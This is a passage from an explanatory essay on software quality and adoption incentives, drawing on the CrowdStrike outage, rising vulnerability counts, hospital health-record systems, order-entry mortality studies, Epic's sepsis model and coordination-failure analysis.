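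The study has limits. Every project used the Team Software Process, a method built around careful reviews, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it. Most of the projects were small, with about six people working for two months, and around a quarter of the fixes were to documentation. Most importantly, the records stop before delivery, so they can't show what a bug costs after release. Menzies and colleagues answered that the older studies had reported enormous increases even before delivery, which should have shown up in their data. Their answer is a good reason to doubt the old curve, but a firm can't use it to work out what its own late fixes will cost.

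Some bugs probably do become much more expensive to fix the longer they are left. Computer Things' *I ****ing hate Science* (2021) tentatively reaches that conclusion after a scathing review of the research. It discusses one analysis which found that the bugs that took six days or longer to fix were problems such as features interfering with each other, which developers can catch more easily in the design than in the finished code. A reader of *Diseased disciplines* argued that if programmers divide up a program badly, everything they later build on it makes the decision harder to reverse. A firm could therefore be right to settle the design carefully and still leave many small bugs for later.

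The old claim is therefore a poor argument that firms harm themselves by releasing early. But the studies behind the dispute mostly measured developers' costs, and users can lose billions to a bug that a programmer can fix in an afternoon.

### One bad update on 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that companies use to detect attacks on their computers. Falcon loads early in Windows startup and runs in the core of the operating system, so a fault in it can crash the computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack, without changing the program.

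On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed millions of computers. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of file introduced in February, which had 21 fields although Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for five months because every file had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never needed the missing value. The July file required an actual comparison in that field, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

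CrowdStrike had tested the new file type, but all twelve automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field. A separate checking tool approved the July file because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. The company then sent the file to all its customers at once.

So CrowdStrike mistakenly treated its existing checks as good enough for an immediate worldwide release. It didn't knowingly ship a bug and plan to fix it later. Customers had run the faulty code for five months without trouble, because customers find only the bugs that their current use triggers.

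CrowdStrike wrote a check for mismatched fields on the day of the crash, and within a week it had stopped Falcon from reading past the end of the list. But a computer that keeps crashing can't download a patch, so staff had to go to the affected machines and repair them by hand. By 29 July about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage did so much damage because airlines, banks and hospitals relied on many of those devices. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, checked which hospital services had stopped responding over the internet. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 affected services,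 239 involved patient care, such as viewing scans or monitoring a fetus. Most of the affected services were back within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

A few of these disruptions would have happened anyway. For one kind of connection, Tully and colleagues counted about 6 failures a day before the outage and 128 on the day itself. They couldn't see from outside whether staff had worked around the problem or whether any patients had been harmed.

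### Who paid for it?

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Healthcare companies lost the most, at $1.9 billion, and six airlines lost about $860 million. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total. It has a commercial interest because it sells insurance against such failures, but Gorelick (2024) reported that another broker and an analytics firm also expected most of the damage to be uninsured.

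Delta Air Lines said the outage cost it $550 million but saved it $50 million in fuel, according to the reporter Jonathan Stempel. Delta sued CrowdStrike, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let the case go ahead. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) quotes Delta's argument that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer.

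CrowdStrike's lawyer expected damages in the "single-digit millions" at most. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* attributes this to a 2022 contract that limits each side's liability and rules out indirect damages. TechTarget quoted a lawyer who thought Delta could escape the limit if it proved something like gross negligence. If the limit holds, CrowdStrike would pay less than 2% of Delta's loss.

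Delta, a large company with its own lawyers, signed that contract and may have accepted the risk in return for a lower price. The 1.4 million passengers whose journeys the outage disrupted had no contract with CrowdStrike, and some had to sue Delta for full refunds. Other victims may have recovered more of their losses. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer argues it owes nothing because third parties have already compensated the airline in full.

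CrowdStrike had a good reason to send the file out quickly, since customers are open to the new attack until they receive it. But a staged release, which starts with a small share of machines, takes little extra time. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. A first stage that size would also expose much rarer bugs. A bug that crashes one machine in 10,000 would almost always get past a test on a single computer, but it would crash about eight of the 85,000.

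Suppose one update in 10,000 is as bad as this one. Counting only the $5.4 billion in losses that Parametrix estimated, a staged release would save customers about $535,000 per update on average. It would be worth doing unless an hour's delay cost customers more than that in total. If CrowdStrike has to pay only a small part of its customers' losses, it saves much less itself, though it also has its reputation to protect.

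After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases and let customers choose when and where to install these files. Cautious customers could now wait, as cautious users can when software has a beta programme. Other software firms had used staged releases for years, so a better arrangement was available before July 2024.

### More flaws than ever, or more people looking?

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue is a public list that assigns a number to each reported security flaw in software or hardware. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

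Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the entries to people searching for flaws with AI. A flaw found in 2026 may have been in the program for a decade, so the extra entries don't mean that software became twice as bad in a year. Infection counts in the English intensive care units had a similar problem, since a unit that took more blood samples would find more infections. The total also depends on who reports, which is why Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks the numbers down by organisation.

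Counting known flaws can even mislead people about which of two programs is better. Suppose two teams search a program independently. One finds 40 flaws and the other finds 50, including 10 of the first team's 40. The second team found a quarter of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about a quarter of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 200. Together the teams know of 80, so about 120 remain unknown.

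In another program, the teams also find 40 and 50 bugs, but 25 of them are found by both teams. The same reasoning gives a total of about 80 bugs (40 × 50 ÷ 25). The teams have found 65 of these, so about 15 remain unknown, compared with 120 in the first program.

Each team found the same number of flaws in both cases, so only the overlap distinguishes the cases. The method works only if the teams search in different ways. If both use the same AI tool, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the program will look safer than it is.

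Most flaws never hurt anyone. Cornelißen cites VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, a share that has stayed steady. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similar share for flaws found with AI. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) therefore advised security teams to consider which flaws attackers are using and which of their own machines are exposed, as well as severity scores. But if the total number of flaws doubles while the share stays steady, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

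Google's researchers count far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck's percentage implies, but they also see an increase. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, they counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, after 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about 66% per month. Over the same eight months, the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 to 10,740.

The researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, not to a surge in flaws unknown to the software's makers. They think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a patch, which shows where the flaw was. If so, fixing a program after release has become riskier for its users, because each patch protects the people who install it but helps attackers break into the computers of those who don't.

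### Does AI make early release safer?

AI tools can add bugs as well as find them. In 2025 the security firm Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 coding tasks that each had a safe and an unsafe solution, and about 45% of the results contained a security flaw. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws, and it chose tasks where mistakes were likely. It didn't give the same tasks to human programmers, so we can't tell from this figure whether AI writes worse code than people do, and the models it tested are now well out of date.

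An earlier experiment, run by Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford in 2022, did have a comparison group. They asked 47 people to write code, some of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant generally wrote less secure code, yet were more likely to think it was secure. That confidence matters for release dates, because a firm that trusts its code too much will stop testing too soon.

Tools that find bugs twice as fast would let the invented firm ship with 25 bugs instead of 50, even if AI-written code started with twice as many bugs. But AI also helps rivals write programs faster. If that doubled the cost of a month's delay, the firm would ship with 50 bugs again. The vulnerability counts can't show which effect is larger, because they record when people found a flaw, not how long the firm tested the program before release.

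### Which programs can come out early?

The same bug rate can be a fair bargain in one kind of software and a way of passing on costs in another.

| Kind of software | Can its users judge it? | Who bears a failure? | Can they recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game or note-taking app | Mostly | The user | Usually |
| Office program | Crashes yes, security no | The firm and its staff | Usually, with backups |
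| Website that stores personal data | Hardly | Its customers | From a crash, but not from a theft |
| Home router or camera | Hardly | The owner and strangers online | Only if someone installs the patch |
| Security software with automatic updates | Hardly | The buyer and its customers | Slowly, if machines won't start |

Early release looks efficient for games and note-taking apps. Players quickly find out whether a game is good, and those who dislike bugs can wait for reviews. The case is less clear for office programs, but a firm loses little by keeping its old version available while others try the new one.

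A single rule for how long to test before release is too crude for a whole product. A company that runs a website can withdraw a faulty page layout within minutes, so it may as well try the layout on real visitors. It should test the code that stores their passwords for much longer, because it can't undo a theft of those passwords.

Users are least likely to get the software they would choose when they buy routers and cameras. Owners can't see the flaws and may never install a patch. Even fully informed owners would buy too little security, because it mostly protects other people. Security software has better-informed buyers, but a bad update can stop thousands of companies at once, so its makers have the most to gain from releasing in stages.

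Hospital software has a further difficulty, since the doctors and nurses who discover its faults are seldom the people who chose it.

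## Why do hospitals buy and keep software that serves them badly?

A hospital uses an electronic health record (EHR) system to store patient records and order drugs and tests. Executives choose the EHR, usually for the whole hospital, but rarely use it themselves. Doctors and nurses work in it all day, and patients can be harmed if it makes the wrong drug easy to order.

Executives sometimes have good reason to overrule the people who will use the software. If each department picked its own program, staff would have trouble following a patient from one department to another. A system that is clumsy in intensive care may still be the best for the hospital as a whole. But an executive comparing two products can see the price and the billing features much more easily than the number of clicks an urgent order takes.

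Doctors' opinions are a weak guide to a system's safety, since doctors can evidently like a system that misses many dangerous orders. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) compared the opinions of 5,689 physicians at 112 hospitals with the results of a safety test. A rating one point better on a five-point scale was associated with a safety score only 1.1 percentage points higher. The paper's tables label 1 as the best rating, which would reverse the result, but its discussion treats higher ratings as better.

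### Thirty billion dollars and a deadline

In 2008 fewer than one in ten American hospitals had even a basic EHR. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals, clinics and doctors money to install one and use it in specified ways. Payments began in 2011, and hospitals that started late received less. From 2015 Medicare cut its payments to hospitals that had not met the requirements for use. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program cost more than $30 billion and raised the share of hospitals with an EHR to over 95%.

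The subsidy caused much of this growth. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that qualified for it with ones that didn't, such as psychiatric hospitals. Adoption sped up from about 3 percentage points a year to 14 among the hospitals that qualified, and from almost nothing to 3 among the rest.

A subsidy deadline gives hospitals a reason to buy software now, even if something better is coming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital can install one system this year or a better one next year. The better one would be worth $1.5 million more to the hospital and $5 million more to its patients. If the hospital would lose $2 million in subsidy by waiting, its executives will buy the worse system. The deadline may still have been good policy, since without it hospitals could have kept putting off the purchase each year to wait for something better.

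The law also required certification, but the certifiers examined each product before hospitals installed it. According to Co and colleagues, the programme's later checks in working hospitals were never effective. In 2017 the US Justice Department accused eClinicalWorks, which sold records software to doctors' offices, of writing the 16 drug codes the certification test required directly into its program, instead of making it able to look up any drug. The company settled for $155 million without admitting wrongdoing.

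Buyers also had trouble warning each other. Ross Koppel and David Kreda reported in 2009 that vendors' contracts often made hospitals and doctors liable for errors even when faulty software had contributed, and could stop customers from discussing the faults. The restrictions on discussion made the market for lemons worse, because a hospital that had learned a system was bad couldn't warn the next buyer. A 2020 federal rule barred vendors of certified products from silencing their customers this way.

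### Leaving can cost more than staying

A hospital that regrets its choice can't easily reverse it. It has years of records in the vendor's format, thousands of staff who know the vendor's interface, and a contract that may have years to run. *Lack of Interoperability as Market Failure* (Tecco, 2014) reports that UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco spent $160 million on a new system in 2012.

The cost of switching systems can lock a hospital into poor software even if its executives make no mistake after the first purchase. Suppose switching would cost $100 million, and the better system would be worth $8 million a year more than the current one for ten years, at the same price. The hospital would gain only $80 million from switching, so the executives are right to stay. Their vendor can even raise its fee by almost $2 million a year without losing them. If a common data format cut the cost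 of switching to $60 million, the vendor would have to improve its offer by at least $2 million a year to keep the hospital.

Switching also carries some risk for patients. The review *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* describes a large academic health system where reports of problems with children's medication rose fivefold, then returned to their old level three months after the switch. Some of the increase may have come from staff reporting problems more often while they learned the new system. A study of Medicare patients, covered in the same review, found no link between switching and a standard set of safety events.

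The experience of the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows how hard it can be to abandon new software partway through installing it. In 2018 the department ordered a replacement for its home-built records system from Cerner, which Oracle bought four years later. At the first hospital, in Spokane, the new software sent more than 11,000 orders to a queue that clinicians didn't know about, and the department's inspector general reported harm to at least 149 patients. The department halted further installations in 2023 but kept the contract. *Lawmakers to subpoena Oracle execs as EHR project costs rise* (Hughes, 2026) reported in September that the contract's ceiling had since nearly tripled, to $27 billion, and that Congress wants Oracle's chairman and chief executive to explain why. The money already spent is no reason to continue, but switching to a third system would mean another conversion,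 more retraining and new early faults.

### When a hospital gains by keeping records to itself

Halle Tecco, who then ran the health investment firm Rock Health, described a friend whom Stanford was treating for a suspected brain tumour. The friend fell into a coma at home one Friday, and the ambulance took her to UCSF, 35 miles from Stanford. Both hospitals used Epic's software, yet UCSF waited four days for her records and had to repeat her tests. Nobody penalised Stanford for the delay, and UCSF earned money from the repeated tests. A weekend shortage of staff may explain much of what happened, but the choice of vendor doesn't, because these hospitals, unlike the two in the record-format game, had already settled on the same system.

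A hospital can lose money by sharing patient records, because sharing makes it easier for patients to move to a rival. If 200 patients a year would leave as a result, and each brings in $3,000 after costs, the hospital loses $600,000 a year. Software vendors have a similar motive to limit sharing. If a vendor's customers can exchange records easily only with each other, a neighbouring hospital has one more reason to buy from that vendor.

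The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 outlawed "information blocking", which ONC, the federal office that regulates health software, describes in *Information Blocking Claims* as interfering with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The law allows exceptions, such as protecting privacy. Since September 2023 a vendor or record exchange has faced fines of up to $1 million per violation. Since July 2024 a hospital has risked losing most of its yearly increase in Medicare rates, a loss the government estimated at about $394,000 for the median hospital. Even with that penalty, the hospital in the example would gain more from blocking than it lost.

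A vendor has more to fear. The health department announced a crackdown on information blocking in September 2025, and developers that block information could lose their certification, according to a headline collected in Healthcare Dive's *Interoperability*. Hospitals need certified software to avoid Medicare penalties, so a vendor that lost certification could lose most of its hospital customers. *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that regulators were handling thousands of claims by October 2026. The claims are unproven, and some will come from people who misunderstood the rules.

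The problem may be shrinking. In a 2019 survey, just over half of the organisations that pass records between hospitals said EHR vendors blocked information at least sometimes. Fewer such organisations now report blocking, though some companies may still do it often (Olsen, July 2026, *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*). Exchange through TEFCA, a national framework of common rules for sharing records, is also growing fast (Olsen, 2026, *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*).

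In October 2026 ONC cut 14 of its certification criteria and revised seven, but delayed its proposed changes to the information-blocking rules, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), had objected to those changes and welcomed the delay.

A vendor can have good reasons for refusing to share patient records. Epic has sued a health information network over alleged misuse of records, and a telehealth company has admitted improper sharing in an Epic court case, according to the same Healthcare Dive collection. Regulators have to work out whether a refusal protects patients or the vendor's market, since vendors will cite privacy in either case.

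### Deaths rose in Pittsburgh and fell at Stanford

Doctors order drugs and tests through a part of the EHR called computerised physician order entry (CPOE). In October 2002 Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed a commercial CPOE system throughout the hospital in six days, expecting fewer errors and deaths.

Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, studied children whom other hospitals had sent to Pittsburgh for specialised care. Of the 1,394 who arrived in the 13 months before computerised physician order entry (CPOE) was installed, 39 died (2.80%). Of the 548 who arrived in the five months after, 36 died (6.57%). At the old rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died. After adjustment for other differences between the children, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with CPOE (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

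A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but something else may have changed too. The study had no comparison hospital, and the five months after installation ran through one winter, while the earlier period covered a whole year.

In *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), Joseph Carcillo, a co-author of the study, described what went wrong. Doctors had been able to write an order by hand in seconds, but an order for a child arriving in intensive care might now take 10 to 20 clicks. While a pharmacist was working on one order, the system was locked and the doctor couldn't add another. Nurses could no longer prepare urgent drugs from a cabinet on the ward without a computer order. *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) reports that the hospital had moved drugs from the bedside to its pharmacy. Some of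 the delay therefore came from the program and some from rules the hospital introduced with it.

The children's hospital at Stanford bought CPOE from the same vendor, Cerner, and switched it on in November 2007. In *Decrease in hospital-wide mortality rate after implementation* (2010), Christopher Longhurst and eight co-authors compared 80,063 hospital stays before the change with 17,432 after it. The adjusted death rate fell by 20%, and they estimated that this meant 36 fewer deaths in 18 months.

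This evidence is weaker than Pittsburgh's. The confidence interval ran from a 0.8% fall to a 40% fall, so the true effect could have been close to zero. Deaths had already fallen once after the hospital set up rapid-response teams in 2005, according to *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Friedman (2010), announcing the study for Stanford, acknowledged that other improvements in care might have contributed.

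Longhurst, who ran clinical computing at the hospital, described the preparations in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013). The project began in January 2006, a month after Pittsburgh published its results. Staff studied other children's hospitals that had installed Cerner's system, and they changed the software extensively. The hospital's board received 32 measurements, including deaths and the time from an urgent order to its result.

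Medication injuries didn't fall significantly at Stanford, but urgent drugs, scans and laboratory results arrived sooner, which Longhurst suggested saved lives. In Pittsburgh, doctors used to write orders while a child was still on the way, but the new system made them wait until the child arrived. The software's effect on how quickly patients were treated could therefore explain both results.

Preparation probably mattered more than the speed of the switch in Pittsburgh's six-day installation, which has become a standard warning against haste. Stanford also switched its system on at a single date, but after nearly two years of preparation. Seattle's children's hospital had used Cerner's system since 2003 and found no rise in deaths. Longhurst also said that Pittsburgh's entire increase in deaths came from the first three months. According to Healthcare Innovation, the Pittsburgh hospital's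 staff found the causes and reversed the increase.

A trial of another children's system supports the idea that the first weeks are dangerous. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, wards switched from paper to electronic prescribing in random order. During the first 70 days, the overall rate of clinical prescribing errors barely changed, but errors that could injure a child rose by 62%.

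Over longer periods, order entry seems to help more often than it hurts. The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled studies of acute-care hospitals and found about half as many preventable drug injuries as with paper orders. It excluded studies of children, and most of the studies it included compared the periods before and after installation. Evidence on deaths is more mixed. Of 54 results collected in *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, 23 showed a significant fall, 29 no significant change and two a rise.

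### Dangerous orders for imaginary patients

A test run by the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit organisation that rates hospital safety, lets hospitals find faults in their software before a patient dies. The hospital enters about a dozen fictitious patients in its own system, with ages, diagnoses and laboratory results, and a clinician orders drugs for them. Most of the orders are dangerous, and nearly all come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The score is the share of dangerous orders that the system warns about or blocks. The test also includes some harmless orders, and a hospital is disqualified if its system flags too many of them.

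*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of these tests at 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so the average system still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. Hospitals did well on simple checks, such as those for drug allergies, but badly on checks that need more information. They caught only a third of the drugs that were unsafe for a patient's diagnosis. The hospitals volunteered for the test, so those that didn't take it might have scored lower.

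The choice of vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation in scores. At least one hospital using each of the nine leading systems had a perfect score, so a hospital with a poor score could often have done much better without changing vendors.

Co and colleagues studied Medi-Span, a database of drug dangers that hospitals connect to their EHRs. They tested it with every warning switched on, then compared the results with those from hospitals that used it.

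| Danger in the order | Medi-Span with all warnings on | Average hospital using it, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 100% | 96.6% |
| Drug interacts with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Drug is unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug is unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Drug would enter the body by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| All tested dangers | 94% | 65.7% |

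Two of the five authors work for Medi-Span's owner, which has an interest in blaming its customers' settings rather than its product. But their conclusion fits the earlier study and results from 2024 that didn't depend on the company's own test. In one group of 16 hospitals with the same EHR and drug database, scores ranged from 26% to 89%.

When hospitals turn warnings off, it is often because doctors who see too many stop reading them. Suppose one system flags 65% of dangerous orders and doctors heed 60% of its warnings, while another flags 94% but interrupts so often that they heed only 30%. The first stops 39% of the dangerous orders and the second only 28%, despite its much better test score. Bates (2019) suspected that some hospitals got high scores by showing too many warnings.

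A hospital can avoid this trade-off by removing the dangerous choice. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is usually fatal if injected into the fluid around the spine, so some hospitals let doctors order it only into a vein. But Wyatt, Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Computer‐based simulation to reduce EHR‐related chemotherapy ordering errors*, found that many chemotherapy errors had no local fix because the vendor's software allowed only limited changes, so they tried training the doctors instead. A hospital may therefore be unable to fix a confusing screen even when it can turn off a useful warning.

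Scores have kept rising, though perhaps more slowly than one popular comparison implies. *What’s driving hospitals’ medication safety advances?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that about 88% of hospitals met Leapfrog's standard in 2024, up from 65.6% in 2018. But 65.6% was also the average test score in 2018, so the comparison may mix the share of hospitals that met the standard with the test score, which is a share of orders. Co and colleagues put recent average scores at about 75%.

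### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic built a model that used data in its EHR to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis and warn staff when the risk was high. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it. The model came from a vendor they already used, and according to the news site STAT, Epic offered some hospitals financial incentives of up to $1 million to use its algorithms.

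Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays from late 2018 to late 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients for each real case. The model caught a third of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709.

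Epic had reported that its model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan, the figure was 63%, where chance would give 50%. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the patients with sepsis it caught had not received antibiotics promptly.

One hospital's results may not hold elsewhere, and Epic objected that hospitals should adjust the model to their own patients. The model also had a design problem, since its inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis. An alarm that relies on these orders can look accurate when tested on old records but still come too late to help.

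In 2022 Epic changed the model to use a more common definition of when sepsis begins and to depend less on antibiotic orders, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes answered the main criticisms, but hospitals could have discovered the same faults earlier by running the model silently for a few months and comparing its warnings with what happened to the patients.

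### Do hospitals test their AI tools now?

Many hospitals say they check the predictive models they use. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 on a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their EHR vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. ONC's figures for 2024 were higher. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 82% checked its accuracy, 74% checked for bias, and 79% evaluated it after installation.

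Hospitals reported these percentages themselves, as they did the near-perfect checklist figures from Ontario. A hospital can truthfully say it evaluated a tool after looking at a few dozen cases, and the percentages don't show how often a bad result led a hospital to switch a tool off.

Testing before installation is also not enough. Co and colleagues warn that an AI tool's performance can vary with local differences in data and drift as those data change. They recommend testing AI tools for drug orders at least once a year with something like the Leapfrog test. In their own results, even simple fixed rules fell from 94% in the laboratory to 66% in hospitals, so a hospital can learn little from an AI tool's certificate about how the tool will work on a particular ward.

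Hospitals will soon have less information for judging predictive tools. Until now, vendors of certified EHRs have had to give customers a "model card" describing how a predictive tool was built and tested. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the October 2026 rule drops this requirement. Large hospitals can demand the information in their contracts or test the tools themselves, but both will be difficult for a small hospital with one overworked computer specialist.

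### Whose interests should the software serve?

An accurate tool can still recommend the wrong thing for the patient. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, argues in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* (2026) that health care has an alignment problem much older than rogue AI, because patients, doctors, hospitals, insurers and manufacturers have always wanted different things. The gaps widened when insurers and governments began paying the bills. He calls this a principal–agent problem, in which the doctor has traditionally been the agent and AI will increasingly take over that role.

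Wachter's first example is a 45-year-old man with a week of back pain and no signs of anything serious. Nearly every guideline advises against an MRI scan, which is expensive and more likely to find a harmless abnormality than a real problem. But an AI tool might recommend the scan if it were set up to protect the hospital from lawsuits, or to increase revenue at a hospital that earns money from each scan.

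The second example has no obviously right answer. Suppose a new Alzheimer's drug slows the disease by several months and costs $250,000 a year. A tool that considers only the patient will always recommend the drug, while one that counts the cost to society usually won't, and Wachter expects people to accuse the latter tool of running "death panels". He concludes that somebody has to choose which values the tool follows, and that better engineering can't replace that choice.

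Wachter thinks the problem will grow as these tools move into the EHR. He uses an AI reference tool called OpenEvidence on his phone several times a day, but it isn't part of his hospital's EHR and can't prepare orders for him. Once a tool can do that, its recommendation becomes the default, and a busy doctor has to make an effort to choose something else.

Doctors have long worked under the same financial pressures, so AI doesn't create the conflict. AI could make the conflict worse by applying one institution's preference to every patient, whereas doctors at least differed from one another. But it could also make that preference easier to detect. A hospital could run Wachter's back-pain patient through its software a thousand times in an afternoon, changing only his insurance, and see whether the advice changes. Nobody could test a thousand doctors that quickly. However, the executives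 who would have to order such a test benefit if the software recommends more scans.

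## Are these coordination failures or something else?

An executive whose hospital earns money from unnecessary scans has little reason to test the software that recommends them, and an agreement with other hospitals wouldn't change that. Some other improvements go unused because institutions would have to agree on them first, and some supposed improvements aren't worth making. Four questions help to tell these cases apart:

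- Could one institution gain by changing alone?
- Would all of them change if each were assured that the others would?
- Does the person who decides bear the result?
- Is the supposed improvement well supported?

The two hospitals stuck on an old record format were in a strict coordination failure. Neither could gain by switching alone, both would switch if assured that the other would, their managers would benefit, and the new format was clearly better. The same assurance would not have been enough for the two hasty software firms, or for the manager who would have lost from a change that helped only patients. If an improvement is doubtful, not adopting it may be wise.

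Real cases are usually mixtures, so the table gives only the typical answers.

| Change | Gain by changing alone? | Would assurance be enough? | Does the decider bear the result? | Well supported? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the infection checklist | Often, depending on how insurers pay | Not needed | Mostly not | Yes | Agency and information |
| Releasing software later | Rarely, if a rival is close | No, each firm would cheat | Partly, but users bear much of the harm | Depends on the product | Prisoner's dilemma and externality, or no problem at all |
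| Sharing patient records | Not much, unless others share too | Yes for similar hospitals, no for one that would lose many patients | Partly | Mostly | Coordination |
| Testing hospital tools before relying on them | Often | Seldom needed | Mostly not | Yes, though many of the tools are not | Agency and weak evidence |

### A hospital could use the checklist alone

A hospital that stocked the right antiseptic and trained its staff could prevent infections even if no neighbouring hospital changed its practices. In six of the Michigan hospitals, the Keystone programme cost about $3,375 for each central-line infection or case of ventilator-associated pneumonia it prevented. Each such infection costs at least $12,000 to treat.

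It is harder to say whether the hospital itself saves money. *Is it financially beneficial for hospitals to prevent nosocomial infections?* (Benenson, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) compared 62 patients who caught central-line infections at a Jerusalem medical centre with 178 similar patients who didn't. Insurers there paid for intensive care by the day. Infected patients stayed longer, so the insurer paid about $14,600 more for each. The hospital spent about $4,000 more per infected patient on tests, drugs and supplies, which left about $10,600 towards salaries and other fixed costs.

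Insurers paid a fixed sum for the operations in the study. An infected wound brought the hospital almost no extra money and cost it about $5,000, including income it lost while the patient occupied a bed.

When an infection prolongs a patient's stay, a full intensive care unit can lose money even if the insurer pays by the day, while a half-empty unit could profit. In Jerusalem, insurers paid about $1,360 a day extra for the first four days of intensive care, and an infection added about 18 days to a patient's stay. If new patients would have filled all those days, the hospital lost about $24,600. This is an upper limit because it assumes a steady queue of patients who each leave within four days.

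American hospital accounts can be just as confusing, and an executive who saw only one measure of profit could easily draw the wrong conclusion about complications. *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances* (2013), a study of twelve hospitals by Eappen and colleagues, reports that the average patient with a complication brought in $8,084 more, after variable costs, than one without. When all costs were counted, the hospitals lost $6,422 on a patient with a complication and made $1,013 on one without.

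Other evidence suggests that hospitals can clearly lose money on infections. Among the cancer patients in *Incidence, risk factors and healthcare costs of central line-associated nosocomial bloodstream infections*, the median payment to the hospital was the same with or without an infection. The hospital's median financial result was a loss of €8,888 on infected patients and a profit of €1,000 on the others.

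Soloway, Kärpänen and Guy (2026), in *Increased cost of care and length of stay*, estimate that each infection in American hospitals in 2022 and 2023 added well over $100,000 to the cost of care. They work for the company whose software they used to identify the infections. Their figure is probably too high because they didn't match patients by time already spent in hospital, and a long stay gives an infection more time to develop.

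None of these calculations depends on what other hospitals do, and a hospital's rivals did nothing to stop it from using the checklist. Insurers and patients often received the benefit of prevention, and executives had trouble seeing their own share of it.

### Sharing records takes two

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two hospitals can each join a record exchange at a cost of 1. If both join, each saves 3 by avoiding repeated tests, for a net gain of 2. A hospital that joins alone loses 1. Managers should join if they think the chance of the other hospital joining is above 1/3. If the hospitals promised each other to join, both would keep the promise, since breaking it would mean giving up the gain of 2.

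This is a strict coordination failure only because a hospital outside the exchange receives nothing. If it could receive records without sending any, it would get the full benefit of 3 and avoid the cost of 1. Each hospital would then prefer to let the other send records, as in a prisoner's dilemma. An exchange can prevent this by giving records only to hospitals that send them.

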